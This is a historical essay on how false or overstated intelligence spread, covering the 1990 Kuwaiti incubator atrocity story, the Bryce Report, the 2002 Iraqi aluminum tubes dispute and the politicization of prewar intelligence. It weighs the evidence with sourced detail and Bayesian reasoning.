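| Date | Source of the claim | Babies |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 1990 | Kuwait's health minister in exile | 22 dead |
| Late September | Kuwait's planning minister | 12 dead |
| November 11 | Ali al-Huwail, a neurosurgeon | 60 to 70 dead |
| November 27 | Ibrahim Bahbahani, an orthodontist, at the UN Security Council | 120 buried, 40 of them by him |
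| December 19 | Amnesty International | 312 dead |
| January 1991 | Al-Huwail again | 92 dead |

Hill & Knowlton also organized the Kuwaiti presentation to the Security Council, where Bahbahani appeared under another name and described himself as a surgeon. Three days later he told Middle East Watch that nobody had examined the bodies to find out when or how the babies had died. In March 1991 he told ABC News that he did not know where the babies had come from and that some might have been stillborn.

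### Endorsement in place of checking

Amnesty's figure of 312 came from an anonymous source who said he had helped bury 72 of the babies. The source was Abdel-Rahman al-Sumait, an internist and, like Bahbahani, a senior member of the Kuwaiti Red Crescent. He later told Middle East Watch that he had never given the figure of 312. He believed the 72 had come from incubators because the drivers who brought the bodies told him so and because many looked premature.

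The drivers' remarks gained authority as they passed from a doctor to a respected human rights organization and then to a president, although nobody added any evidence. Bush's publicists said he kept Amnesty's report close at hand as he planned for war. Lantos later defended Nayirah by pointing out that Amnesty had published similar accounts. Hill & Knowlton's chief executive defended her by saying Bahbahani had corroborated her story at the United Nations, but his own firm had organized that appearance.

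A simple check would have cast doubt on the claim that soldiers emptied 312 incubators. Exiled Kuwaiti health officials estimated that the whole country had about 200. The Maternity Hospital, where most of the killings were supposed to have happened, had about 90. An Egyptian doctor who worked in its intensive care unit said only 18 had babies in them by the second or third week of August.

Amnesty International (1991) later explained that the allegations had come from several medical sources and were consistent with Iraq's record, which included torturing children and killing thousands of people with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. Under Bayes' rule, that record justified higher starting odds that the allegations were true, but it did not make the testimony stronger evidence, since anyone inventing an atrocity would choose one that fit the record. Iraqi troops were also looting hospitals,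 which made the incubator story more believable.

Iraq also made the story hard to disprove. It barred independent investigators, and its deputy prime minister threatened to cut off the leg of anyone who entered Kuwait without permission to conduct an inquiry. In October, Iraqi officials escorted some journalists to a maternity hospital, where doctors denied the story, but doctors under Iraqi control might have denied it whether or not it was true. The journalists also saw incubators, but Kuwaiti officials said the Iraqis had brought them back for the visit.

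Middle East Watch could not enter Kuwait either but judged the story better, so lack of access doesn't fully excuse the mistake. Its researchers interviewed dozens of doctors and other health workers who had escaped, many with firsthand knowledge of the large maternity units. Most flatly denied that the killings had happened, and by late 1990 the organization thought the allegations were "at best, highly exaggerated." Some health workers said groups linked to the exiled government had told them not to speak publicly unless they supported the story.

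Even so, before the war Middle East Watch said publicly only that it could not independently confirm the deaths. It did not mention that most of its witnesses denied them. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times (1991) called the story untrue, but the column ran on January 17, after the bombing had begun.

### The vote and public opinion

On January 12, 1991, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to authorize war and the House voted 250 to 183, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, January 12, 1991*. By one count, seven senators had cited Nayirah's testimony in speeches supporting the use of force. The resolution would have failed 49 to 50 in the Senate if three senators had switched from yes to no, while defeating it in the House would have taken 34 such switches.

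Of the 52 senators who voted yes, 42 were Republicans voting with a Republican president, and nobody has shown that any of the other ten would have voted differently without the incubator story. People think the testimony may have decided the vote mainly because the margin was narrow. Senators use speeches to justify their votes, so the examples they give may not be what persuaded them. Middle East Watch reports that the story changed the minds of several Australian senators, who gave their prime minister the majority he needed, but it does not name them or cite a source.

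The story's effect on public opinion is also uncertain. Hill & Knowlton apparently chose it after testing several atrocities on focus groups, according to MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992). If so, the firm had reason to think the story would arouse people's emotions, but it could do that without changing their minds about a war. The political scientist John Mueller, who collected the period's polls in *Policy and Opinion in the Gulf War* (1994), found that support for going to war changed little in the months before it began.

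### What investigators found

After Iraqi forces withdrew from Kuwait in late February 1991, a Middle East Watch team visited the hospitals named in the stories. Al-Addan Hospital still had about 25 incubators, as many as before the invasion. Its director, who had been on duty until December, said no one had thrown babies out of them. At the Maternity Hospital, the team found every incubator, including some that the staff had hidden from the Iraqis. Staff at both hospitals said the killings had not happened there but might have happened somewhere else.

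The records of al-Rigga cemetery suggested how the story might have started. On August 24 workers had buried 30 infants and fetuses, more than in a usual month. But 19 had died before the invasion, and the other 11 at different hospitals over three weeks. Bodies had piled up in the morgues because families had fled or were afraid to pass Iraqi checkpoints. Volunteers who saw so many small bodies at once could honestly have believed the rumor.

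Some babies probably did die because of the occupation. Many nurses had fled or stayed at home, and medicine was running short. The head of the maternity hospital told ABC that the babies had died because nobody was there to care for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Reportedly Deny Iraqis Took Away Babies' Incubators*.

Amnesty rechecked the story early in 1991, when doubts arose, and stood by its claim that babies had died on a large scale. After its own team visited Kuwait, it withdrew the claim on April 19, seven weeks after the war ended, saying that the story "did not stand up."

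In January 1992 John MacArthur, the publisher of *Harper's Magazine*, revealed who Nayirah was. The Kuwaiti government stood by her, and a 26-year-old man came forward to say he had seen Iraqis dump babies out of incubators at the Maternity Hospital (Stars and Stripes (1992)). The US embassy's cable described different events at al-Addan hospital, where it said an Iraqi officer disconnected a baby's oxygen, four babies died within a day, and soldiers locked the equipment in another room. Middle East Watch pointed out that this contradicted Nayirah's claim that the soldiers took the incubators away. It also noted that nobody defending the story had named a dead baby or bereaved parent.

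Kuwait then hired the investigation firm Kroll Associates, which conducted more than 250 interviews. Nayirah told Kroll that she had never volunteered at the hospital, but had stopped by for a few minutes and seen one baby outside an incubator for "no more than a moment." Kroll still blamed Iraqi forces for babies' deaths in its report, but its interviews with her are the strongest evidence that her testimony was fabricated.

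Responsibility for the fabrication is less clear. MERIP writes that Hill & Knowlton coached Nayirah, while the firm's chief executive said it had never knowingly helped produce deceptive testimony. MacArthur himself said that nobody could prove the firm had invented the story, according to Green Left's *The company that brought you the Gulf War*. Some of the doctors may have been repeating a rumor they believed. A small part of the story may have been true. A head nurse at another hospital reported two missing incubators, both empty when they disappeared, and in September 1992 Iraq returned two incubators with other stolen medical equipment.

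The story continued to be presented as true after it was corrected. In November 1992, a US Army report on Iraqi war crimes still presented the deaths of 120 infants as fact, according to the National Security Archive. Years later, the Hill & Knowlton executive who had supervised the account still defended the story in a broadcast debate (PR Watch's *Former H&K Exec Still Defends Iraqi Baby Killing Stories*).

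### The Bryce Report

In May 1915 a British government committee published a report on German crimes in Belgium, which Germany had invaded the previous August. Its chairman, James Bryce, was a historian and former ambassador to Washington whom many Americans admired. The committee had about 1,200 statements, mostly from Belgian refugees. Lawyers had taken them without putting the witnesses under oath, and no committee member questioned the witnesses. Bryce's reputation, like Amnesty's in 1990, reassured readers who had no way to check the stories.

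The report's main charge was true. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer counted about 6,500 civilians whom German troops deliberately killed in Belgium and France in the first months of the war. The soldiers believed that civilians were shooting at them, but Horne and Kramer found that this was almost entirely a delusion, often set off when panicking German units fired on one another. Germany published its own collection of testimony, some of it manipulated, to blame Belgian civilians.

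But the Bryce Report also contained stories that nobody has been able to confirm, such as one about a soldier who carried a small child on his bayonet while he and his comrades sang. Historians generally regard the most sensational mutilation stories as inventions. The accounts of rape are harder to judge, because rapes did take place and many would have gone unrecorded.

The German army committed the mass killings that were the Bryce Report's main subject, though witnesses embellished their accounts. Iraqi forces killed hundreds of people in Kuwait, but investigators found no evidence of the incubator killings that made Nayirah famous. In both cases, people who learned that the most memorable detail was false had reason to doubt the rest. After the First World War, many people in Britain and the United States came to dismiss the Belgian atrocities as propaganda, including the real massacres.

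### Did exposed fabrications make people doubt the Holocaust?

Middle East Watch writes that false atrocity stories from the First World War contributed to skepticism about Nazi death camps in the Second, but offers no evidence. The best evidence for this is an August 1943 note by Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. He wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of the First World War story that Germans had boiled down corpses for fat. He called that story a "grotesque lie" and said it had led people to brush aside true accounts of German crimes. That month Britain and the United States removed a reference to gas chambers from a joint declaration on German crimes in Poland.

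This shows that an old fabrication influenced at least one senior official, although the story he remembered came from wartime newspapers, not from Bryce. He gave another reason for his doubts in the same note, writing that Poles, and Jews even more, tended to exaggerate German atrocities. In December 1942, the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews despite the memory of earlier propaganda.

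In a Gallup poll in January 1943, 47 percent of Americans believed that two million Jews had been killed, while 29 percent thought it was just a rumor. The pollsters did not ask why people doubted it. Some may have remembered the false stories about Belgium, but others may have been prejudiced or unable to imagine murder on that scale. Later that year Jan Karski, a courier from the Polish resistance, described what he had seen to Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court. By Karski's account, Frankfurter said he was unable to believe him, but was not calling him a liar.

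## The aluminum tubes and dissent that readers did not see

Iraq tried to buy aluminum tubes in 2001 and 2002, and the US government had samples from a seized shipment that engineers could measure. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Its analysts put their objections in writing, as did the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). But officials left out the analysts' reasons as they shortened the assessment for busier and less specialized readers.

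In December 2000 the agencies still thought Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons program. Early the next year they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes from Hong Kong, according to PeaceLink's *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*. In some later attempts Iraq sought more than 100,000. The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a very hard and strong aluminum alloy. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose, because tubes of that alloy and width could be useful in a nuclear program.

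### A rocket or a rotor

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift toward the wall, while the lighter ones needed for a bomb stay nearer the center. Each machine separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them, which run continuously for years. A rotor therefore has to be light, strong and almost perfectly balanced.

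On April 10, 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program." Department of Energy analysts replied the next day that the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. Within a month they found that Iraq already made an 81 mm rocket, the Nasser 81, from similar tubes. In 1996 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found more than 66,000 such tubes at a military factory.

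The CIA said instead that the dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge by the engineer Gernot Zippe. It also pointed to an older design by the American physicist Jesse Beams. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence collected the figures:

| | Tubes Iraq sought | Iraq's rocket tubes | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
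| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | A different aluminum alloy | Duralumin |

The tubes matched the rocket on every listed specification. They resembled Zippe's rotor in inside diameter and Beams's in length and wall thickness. When Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq was supposedly building, the CIA's centrifuge analyst suggested that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could say. A CIA chart listed the wall of Zippe's rotor as up to 2.8 mm thick and omitted the rocket. The Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who told them his rotor walls had never been thicker than 1 mm.

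The CIA had a reasonable argument that Iraq might choose an old-fashioned design. Before 1991 Iraq had built centrifuges with aluminum rotors largely on its own, whereas its better carbon-fiber machines had depended on German engineers and imported parts. Iraq might now return to the kind it could build without that help. The Energy Department answered that nobody had ever made the Beams design work beyond a pilot plant. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq's carbon-fiber prototype could do four to five times as much enrichment as a machine with an 81 mm aluminum rotor. One Energy analyst's first reaction was "we should just give them the tubes," because he was so sure that Iraq would fail with them.

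The two sides also disagreed about how Iraq had ordered and tested the tubes.

| Evidence | CIA: centrifuges | Energy: rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Tight manufacturing tolerances | Stricter than rockets need | Looser than rotors need; inexperienced engineers often overspecify |
| 60,000 or more tubes | Iraq overbought to allow for rejects | Far too many for a plausible centrifuge plant |
| Anodized (protective) coating | Iraqis thought rotors needed it | Unnecessary in a rotor, common on rockets |
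| Pressure tests | They imitated the stress on a spinning rotor | They are a normal test for rocket casings |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | High enough to suggest a special project | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27 for similar tubes |
| Purchases through middlemen | Iraq was hiding a nuclear program | Iraq had to hide any purchase of these tubes |

The tolerances were the CIA's best evidence. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, supported the CIA by calling the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 and had not seen the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The center compared the tubes with the American Mark 66 rocket in a chart that omitted 25 pages of that rocket's tolerances. Engineers who worked on the Mark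 66 told the CIA in January 2003 that the Iraqi tubes were more precise than necessary but perfectly usable.

A CIA officer had suggested getting the Medusa rocket's specifications. The WMD Commission found that the agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee that he had twice asked a foreign government for information about the rocket and received none.

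In early 2003, IAEA inspectors found a simpler explanation for the tubes' tolerances. An Iraqi engineer told them that his ministry had demanded a better rocket without major changes to the design. Since Iraq already had the other parts, he tightened the specifications for the tubes. The inspectors traced each change through the ministry's paperwork to a matching purchase request.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, also concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It found no sign of work on an 81 mm rotor. Iraq also had 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them to help make rockets. Some of the group's evidence fit its conclusion less well. Just before the war, Iraq had accepted lower-quality Iraqi-made tubes for the same rockets, so it is unclear why it kept trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed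 this to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of superiors.

### Could be used and would be used

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make the tubes into centrifuge rotors. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence of a revived nuclear program. But tubes of that alloy and size could be made into rotors even if Iraq intended them for rockets, so this possibility did not help show which use Iraq intended. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was about 1.

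The tubes' exact match with Iraq's rocket was much better evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the tubes are for centrifuges. A match is almost certain if they are for rockets. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 chance that Iraq would order centrifuge tubes in rocket dimensions, perhaps as a disguise. The match then changes the odds to 3 to 10, which lowers the probability of centrifuges from 75 percent to 23 percent.

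The CIA avoided that conclusion by calling the rocket explanation a "cover story." Contrary evidence was then disregarded, as were the failed searches for Curveball's trucks. But Iraq could not legally import the tubes for rockets either, so a cover story about rockets would not have protected the imports. Jafar Diya Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, made much the same point after the war.

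The CIA hired contractors to find out whether the tubes could survive as rotors. The stress in a thin spinning tube depends on how fast its wall is moving:

stress ≈ density × speed²

To enrich uranium in a Zippe-type machine, a tube of this width would have to turn about 90,000 times a minute, with its outer surface moving at roughly 380 meters per second. The October estimate reported that a tube had reached 60,000 turns a minute. Because stress rises with the square of speed, a tube turning at two-thirds of the required speed bears only four-ninths of the stress it would face at full speed.

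In January 2003 the CIA reported that a tube had run at full speed for two hours. In May, after the invasion and questions from the Energy Department, it changed this to 65 minutes. It also disclosed that there had been 31 tests, not five, and that only one sample had reached 90,000 turns per minute without apparent damage. By the department's account, the contractors ran some tubes until they failed, at 96,000 to 100,100 turns per minute, which was 7 to 11 percent above the operating speed. The department wanted a margin of about 20 percent. Asked why the CIA had not involved the department, the centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

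The experts who supported the CIA were less independent than they looked, so their agreement was another case of false corroboration. The DIA had found a CIA presentation "very compelling," and the CIA became more confident because the Army center agreed with it. In September 2002 the CIA gave another team of contractors a stack of its own material and the center's analysis. The team endorsed both a day later without speaking to the Energy Department.

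### An estimate in three weeks

Senators began asking for a National Intelligence Estimate on September 9, 2002, as Congress debated military action. CIA Director George Tenet had ordered one by September 12. The National Intelligence Council sent the agencies a draft on September 23 and met with their analysts for a day on September 25. The agency heads approved the estimate on October 1.

To save time, the council's officers assembled the estimate from existing papers. They took the main text on the tubes from a CIA paper subtitled "Evidence of a Renewed Uranium Enrichment Program," so those who disagreed with the CIA had to add their objections to its text. The officers also skipped the usual review by outside experts. The council's vice chairman told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus," but Energy officials said most scientists at their own laboratories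 disagreed with the CIA about the tubes.

Tenet told the committee that he had not known about the dispute until mid-September, although it was by then almost a year and a half old. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes, without adding evidence for its view. It sent most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not respond to them.

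In the estimate, most agencies judged that Iraq was "reconstituting" its nuclear weapons program, meaning it was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. INR alone disagreed. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, Iraq's efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

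The WMD Commission called this position flawed. Energy conceded that nothing showed the magnets were for a nuclear program, and the main report about African uranium turned out to be based on forged documents. One Energy analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. He denied any political pressure. Energy had also written in July 2002, before anyone asked for the estimate, that Saddam Hussein seemed to be trying to rebuild the program, so it did not invent its position for the estimate.

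The Energy Department's vote made the majority look stronger than it was. The other agencies relied heavily on the tubes and gave little weight to the uranium reports, while Energy did the reverse. A reader who counted agencies would see broad agreement on the conclusion, even though the agencies disagreed about which evidence supported it.

### How the doubts got shorter

The full estimate was about 90 pages long, and Energy and INR both used it to explain at length why they disagreed with the assessment of the tubes. INR's doubts about uranium were harder to find, because the claim that Iraq was "vigorously" seeking it appeared on page 24, while INR's comment that the African reports were "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. The Senate committee found that the comment had ended up there by accident, partly because of the rush to finish the estimate.

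The CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the summary at the front, also contained the dissents. Most agencies considered the tubes and other purchases "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment program. Energy's disagreement followed in parentheses, without its reasons. In two paragraphs at the end, INR called the tubes "poorly suited" to centrifuges and said they were probably for artillery rockets. But nobody mentioned that Iraq already had a rocket with exactly the same dimensions as the tubes, the fact that would have best helped a nonexpert decide who was right.

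The confidence ratings were confusing too. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its nuclear program and expanding its weapons programs in some areas, but only "moderate confidence" that it would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. The WMD Commission treated the judgment that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program as one of moderate confidence, although a reader could easily have thought it was high.

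The president received a separate, shorter summary, in which INR judged that the evidence indicated "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort." In the key judgments, INR had written that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to keep and acquire nuclear-related capabilities. The two statements are compatible, because Iraq could preserve skills without restarting a program, but a quick reader of both might not have known whether INR thought the effort was small or large. The journalist Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that the president's summary also mentioned Energy's and INR's view of the tubes. If so, the dissent fit in a very short document, and lack of space alone does not explain its absence from speeches.

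The CIA published a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), three days after the agency heads approved the estimate. The classified key judgments began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the white paper began "Iraq has continued," which turned a judgment into a statement of fact. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the public version left out. The white paper also omitted INR's alternative view. Its body still included the view of "some" specialists that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but it did not identify them, so the public could not tell that they included the government's own nuclear experts. The key judgments with the dissents became public only on July 18, 2003, four months after the invasion, according to the National Security Archive's *What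 the President Leaked* (2006).

In speeches and interviews, officials often left out even the word "some." According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, senior officials repeatedly said before the war that Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 tubes for centrifuges. National security adviser Condoleezza Rice said on television in September 2002 that the tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programs. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush called them suitable for nuclear weapons production and did not mention the disagreement.

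Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council in February that experts disagreed about the tubes, then argued that they were meant for centrifuges, partly because of their tolerances. He attributed the rocket explanation to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves," without saying that his own department's intelligence bureau was among those experts.

Classified papers also omitted the dissent. In December 2002 CIA analysts wrote a response to Iraq's declaration of its weapons and called it a "U.S. Analysis." They treated the tubes' absence from the declaration as suspicious and left out Energy's and INR's views. The paper went to the president before analysts from either agency could review it. When an INR analyst complained, an Energy analyst wrote back that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and the uranium story.

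### Whether a recorded dissent does any work

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate in a secure room before they voted on October 10 and 11. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the summary, according to congressional aides responsible for the documents. The Senate authorized war by 77 votes to 23 and the House by 296 to 133. The number of readers is only a rough measure of how many members knew about the dispute, because the summary mentioned it and some members heard about it in briefings. Members who relied on the summary or briefings knew of the dissent but had little information with which to judge it.

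Reading more might not have changed votes. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, later wrote that the contrast between the classified estimate and the white paper had made him distrust the administration. He voted no, but he had already thought a war in Iraq would distract from fighting terrorists. INR's head, Carl Ford, raised his bureau's doubts directly with senior officials, according to the Arms Control Association. He told the Senate committee that if Powell did not accept INR's analysis, "it's our fault, not his."

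Although few people read the written objections on the tubes at the time, the objections later enabled the Senate committee and the WMD Commission to establish what the agencies had known and when. Without them, the error would have looked unavoidable.

But recording a dissent can also end an argument too early. An Energy Department analyst quoted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* thought the process had turned out fair because "we got our position in there." The agencies then had two positions on a question they could have largely settled by looking up the dimensions of a rocket. Later rules about dissent, discussed below, made disagreements easier to see, but readers still need to know what evidence would resolve them.

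### Why INR was right

INR accepted the judgment of Energy's experts on the engineering of the tubes instead of working it out independently, so the two dissents should not count as separate findings. INR added that Iraq wanted too many tubes, had tested them in a way that was unusual for rotors and had been surprisingly careless about secrecy. The point about testing was good, since manufacturers routinely pressure-test rocket casings. The point about secrecy was weaker, because Iraq used middlemen even for everyday goods it could buy legally.

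On the wider question, INR had the better method. It accepted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq might be rebuilding its program, but it found the evidence inadequate and refused to guess when Iraq would have a bomb. The other agencies started from Iraq's history of deception and interpreted ambiguous purchases with that history in mind. They had reason to be suspicious, since they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war, but as with the incubator story, Iraq's record did not make the new evidence any stronger.

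INR was less cautious about some other claims. The estimate was also wrong to judge that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and INR recorded no dissent from that judgment. One INR analyst disagreed with the claim that Iraq was developing a drone probably intended to spread germs, but did not join the Air Force's written objection. He told the Senate committee that this was probably "an example of the speed of the process."

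## Politicization and stovepiping before the Iraq war

The CIA's mistake about the tubes suited an administration that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and critics suspected that officials had pushed analysts into it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 2004 and the WMD Commission in 2005 looked for analysts who had changed their judgments under pressure and found none. But that finding depends on what counts as politicization. Slate's *The Big Idea* pointed out that the commission took its definition from the CIA's ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints and defines politicization as "alteration of analytical judgments under pressure to reach a particular conclusion." That definition does not cover an official who avoids asking an awkward question or an analyst who softens a draft before anyone objects to it.

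### Five forms of politicization

| Form | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | An official tells analysts what to conclude | Did a judgment change after an instruction, without new evidence? |
| Selective requests | Officials ask mainly for material that helps their case | Did they also ask what an undecided leader would need to know? |
| Repeated questioning | Officials keep sending back unwelcome answers | Did they question welcome answers as hard, and did the answers move their way? |
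| Public commitment | Leaders announce a conclusion that would be costly to withdraw | Did they announce it before the assessment, and stick to it when the evidence changed? |
| Anticipation | Analysts or their managers write what they expect leaders to want | Did convenient drafts pass review more easily than inconvenient ones? |

Nobody has produced a direct order telling analysts what to conclude about Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee's unanimous report, which OnTheIssues excerpts, found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure" them. It also cleared Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA. Analysts who had given in to pressure might not have admitted it to investigators, but an explicit order would probably have left a document or a witness angry enough to report it.

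The evidence of selective requests is stronger. Paul Pillar coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) quotes, he wrote that no administration policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Senators had requested the October 2002 estimate. The agencies decided on their own to study what might happen in Iraq after an invasion, which a leader who was still deciding would have wanted to know. But officials kept asking for more about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pillar compared the agencies' work to turning over rocks in a field, where analysts who are repeatedly pointed to the same few rocks will learn a lot about what is under those and little about the rest. Officials did receive briefings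 and reports on Iraq without having to ask, so the lack of formal requests does not prove that they were uninterested, but the pattern is what one would expect if they had already decided to invade.

Repeated questioning is harder to judge, because a conscientious leader would also ask many questions before a war. The CIA's ombudsman said the "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency, and Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, cited him as evidence of pressure (PBS (2004)). FPRI's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006) argues that policymakers often rephrase a question to see if the answer changes, an annoying habit that mostly appears when the stakes are high. Some analysts told the committee that the questions had made them reread their files and find reports they had overlooked.

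A better test of politicization is whether assessments changed under pressure. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued that politicized assessments would have converged with what the White House wanted, and that "on Iraq and terrorism, they never did." Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes this argument, which Jervis made in reply to a report that the CIA's head of analysis, Jami Miscik, had threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her. He pointed out that her complaint was about al-Qaeda, on which the CIA held its ground, not weapons.

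In a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda, the CIA described its approach as "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections." The agency looked for the links officials wanted, but it did not claim to have found them and called the relationship murky.

Anticipating what policymakers want leaves the least evidence, because nobody has to give an instruction and the analyst may not notice doing it. Pillar wrote that papers got through review more easily if they suited the administration. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* countered that the pressure he described came from inside the agencies. The pressure did come from inside, but managers may have been easier on those papers because they knew what the White House wanted. Just after the invasion began, an intelligence official told the New York Times (2003) that on subjects the administration cared about intensely,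 "you become less of an analyst and more of a reports officer," who passes on information without interpreting it. The Energy Department analyst described something similar when he said his department had not wanted to contradict the case for war.

Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball. The WMD Commission had described their cases just after concluding that there had been no politicization. The removals show how managers treated bad news, but they happened after the invasion, so they cannot have frightened anyone into the judgments of October 2002.

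Leaders took public positions before analysts wrote the estimate. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Rockefeller complained that analysts had to give their judgments after the most senior officials had "forcefully and repeatedly stated their conclusions publicly," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. In October, the CIA had the White House remove a claim about African uranium from a speech, but President Bush made a similar claim in January 2003. In March, inspectors reported that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forgeries.

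### The Pentagon's briefing on al-Qaeda

Stovepiping lets officials bypass analysts who will not change their conclusions. The best-documented case before the war involved Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon, which advises the defense secretary and is not an intelligence agency. In 2002 some of its staff reread intelligence agencies' reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda and described a much closer relationship between the two than the CIA did.

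The Office of Special Plans, a unit under Feith that dealt with Iraq policy, had no part in this work, though many accounts, including the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-official defends claim on Iraq, Al Qaeda*, connect the two. In *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), its rebuttal to investigators, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy says that a special assistant to Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz and two people on loan from the DIA wrote the work.

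One of the two, an analyst with 25 years' experience, had found a 1998 CIA report that mentioned Osama bin Laden receiving training from an Iraqi service. In the spring of 2002 she urged the DIA to circulate the underlying reports to all the agencies. By her account, a senior military intelligence analyst objected that this would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz." He also gave a legitimate reason, that the information was old and minor. But if she quoted him correctly, he was politicizing intelligence too, because he judged a report partly by whom it would help.

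In July Wolfowitz asked for a briefing that did not assume, as many analysts did, that Iraq's secular government and Islamic extremists would refuse to work together. The DIA analyst prepared a memo titled "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case." She argued that the agencies were demanding courtroom proof and that they should find Iraq "complicit in supporting al-Qaida terrorist activities." Leaders often have to act on less than courtroom proof, but that does not make the evidence any stronger. On August 14 a senior DIA terrorism analyst answered the memo's 26 points and disagreed with more than half.

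The staff gave the briefing three times and changed it for each audience.

| Date in 2002 | Audience | Wording on Iraqi "coordination" over September 11 | Slide criticizing the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 8 | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld | "One indication" | Included |
| August 15 | CIA Director George Tenet | "One possible indication" | Left out |
| September 16 | Deputy national security adviser Stephen Hadley and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby | "Some indications of possible" coordination | Included |

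All three versions listed an April 2001 meeting in Prague as a "known" contact. The Czech intelligence service had reported that Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, met an Iraqi intelligence officer there. US agencies could not verify the report and doubted its source, although the Czechs stood by him until 2006. The White House version had an extra slide about the meeting. It also referred to "some indications" of coordination where the earlier versions had "one," though according to the policy office's rebuttal, the reference was based on the Czech report alone.

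The briefing also stated that intelligence "indicates cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship." The CIA and the DIA disavowed that description, according to Senator Carl Levin's *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (2007). The policy office replied that the sentence was on a slide about what each side might want from a relationship and referred only to the kinds of help listed there. Even with that narrower meaning, the sentence made a claim about what the intelligence showed.

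The Pentagon and the CIA disagreed less on some points than the later controversy suggests. In October 2002 Tenet wrote to the Senate that there was "solid reporting" of senior contacts going back a decade, and that Iraq had reportedly trained al-Qaeda members to use poisons and gases. The policy office cited this letter in its defense. The main source for the training claim was a captured militant, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the DIA had suspected of lying as early as February 2002. He recanted in 2004. Tenet's letter shows that the CIA was also willing to pass on weak reports, but it does not support the briefing's stronger claim of a mature relationship. After the war, captured documents and interrogations "all confirmed" that Saddam's government had not been cooperating directly with al-Qaeda, according to the New York Sun's *Defense Report Discounts Saddam's Links to Al Qaeda*.

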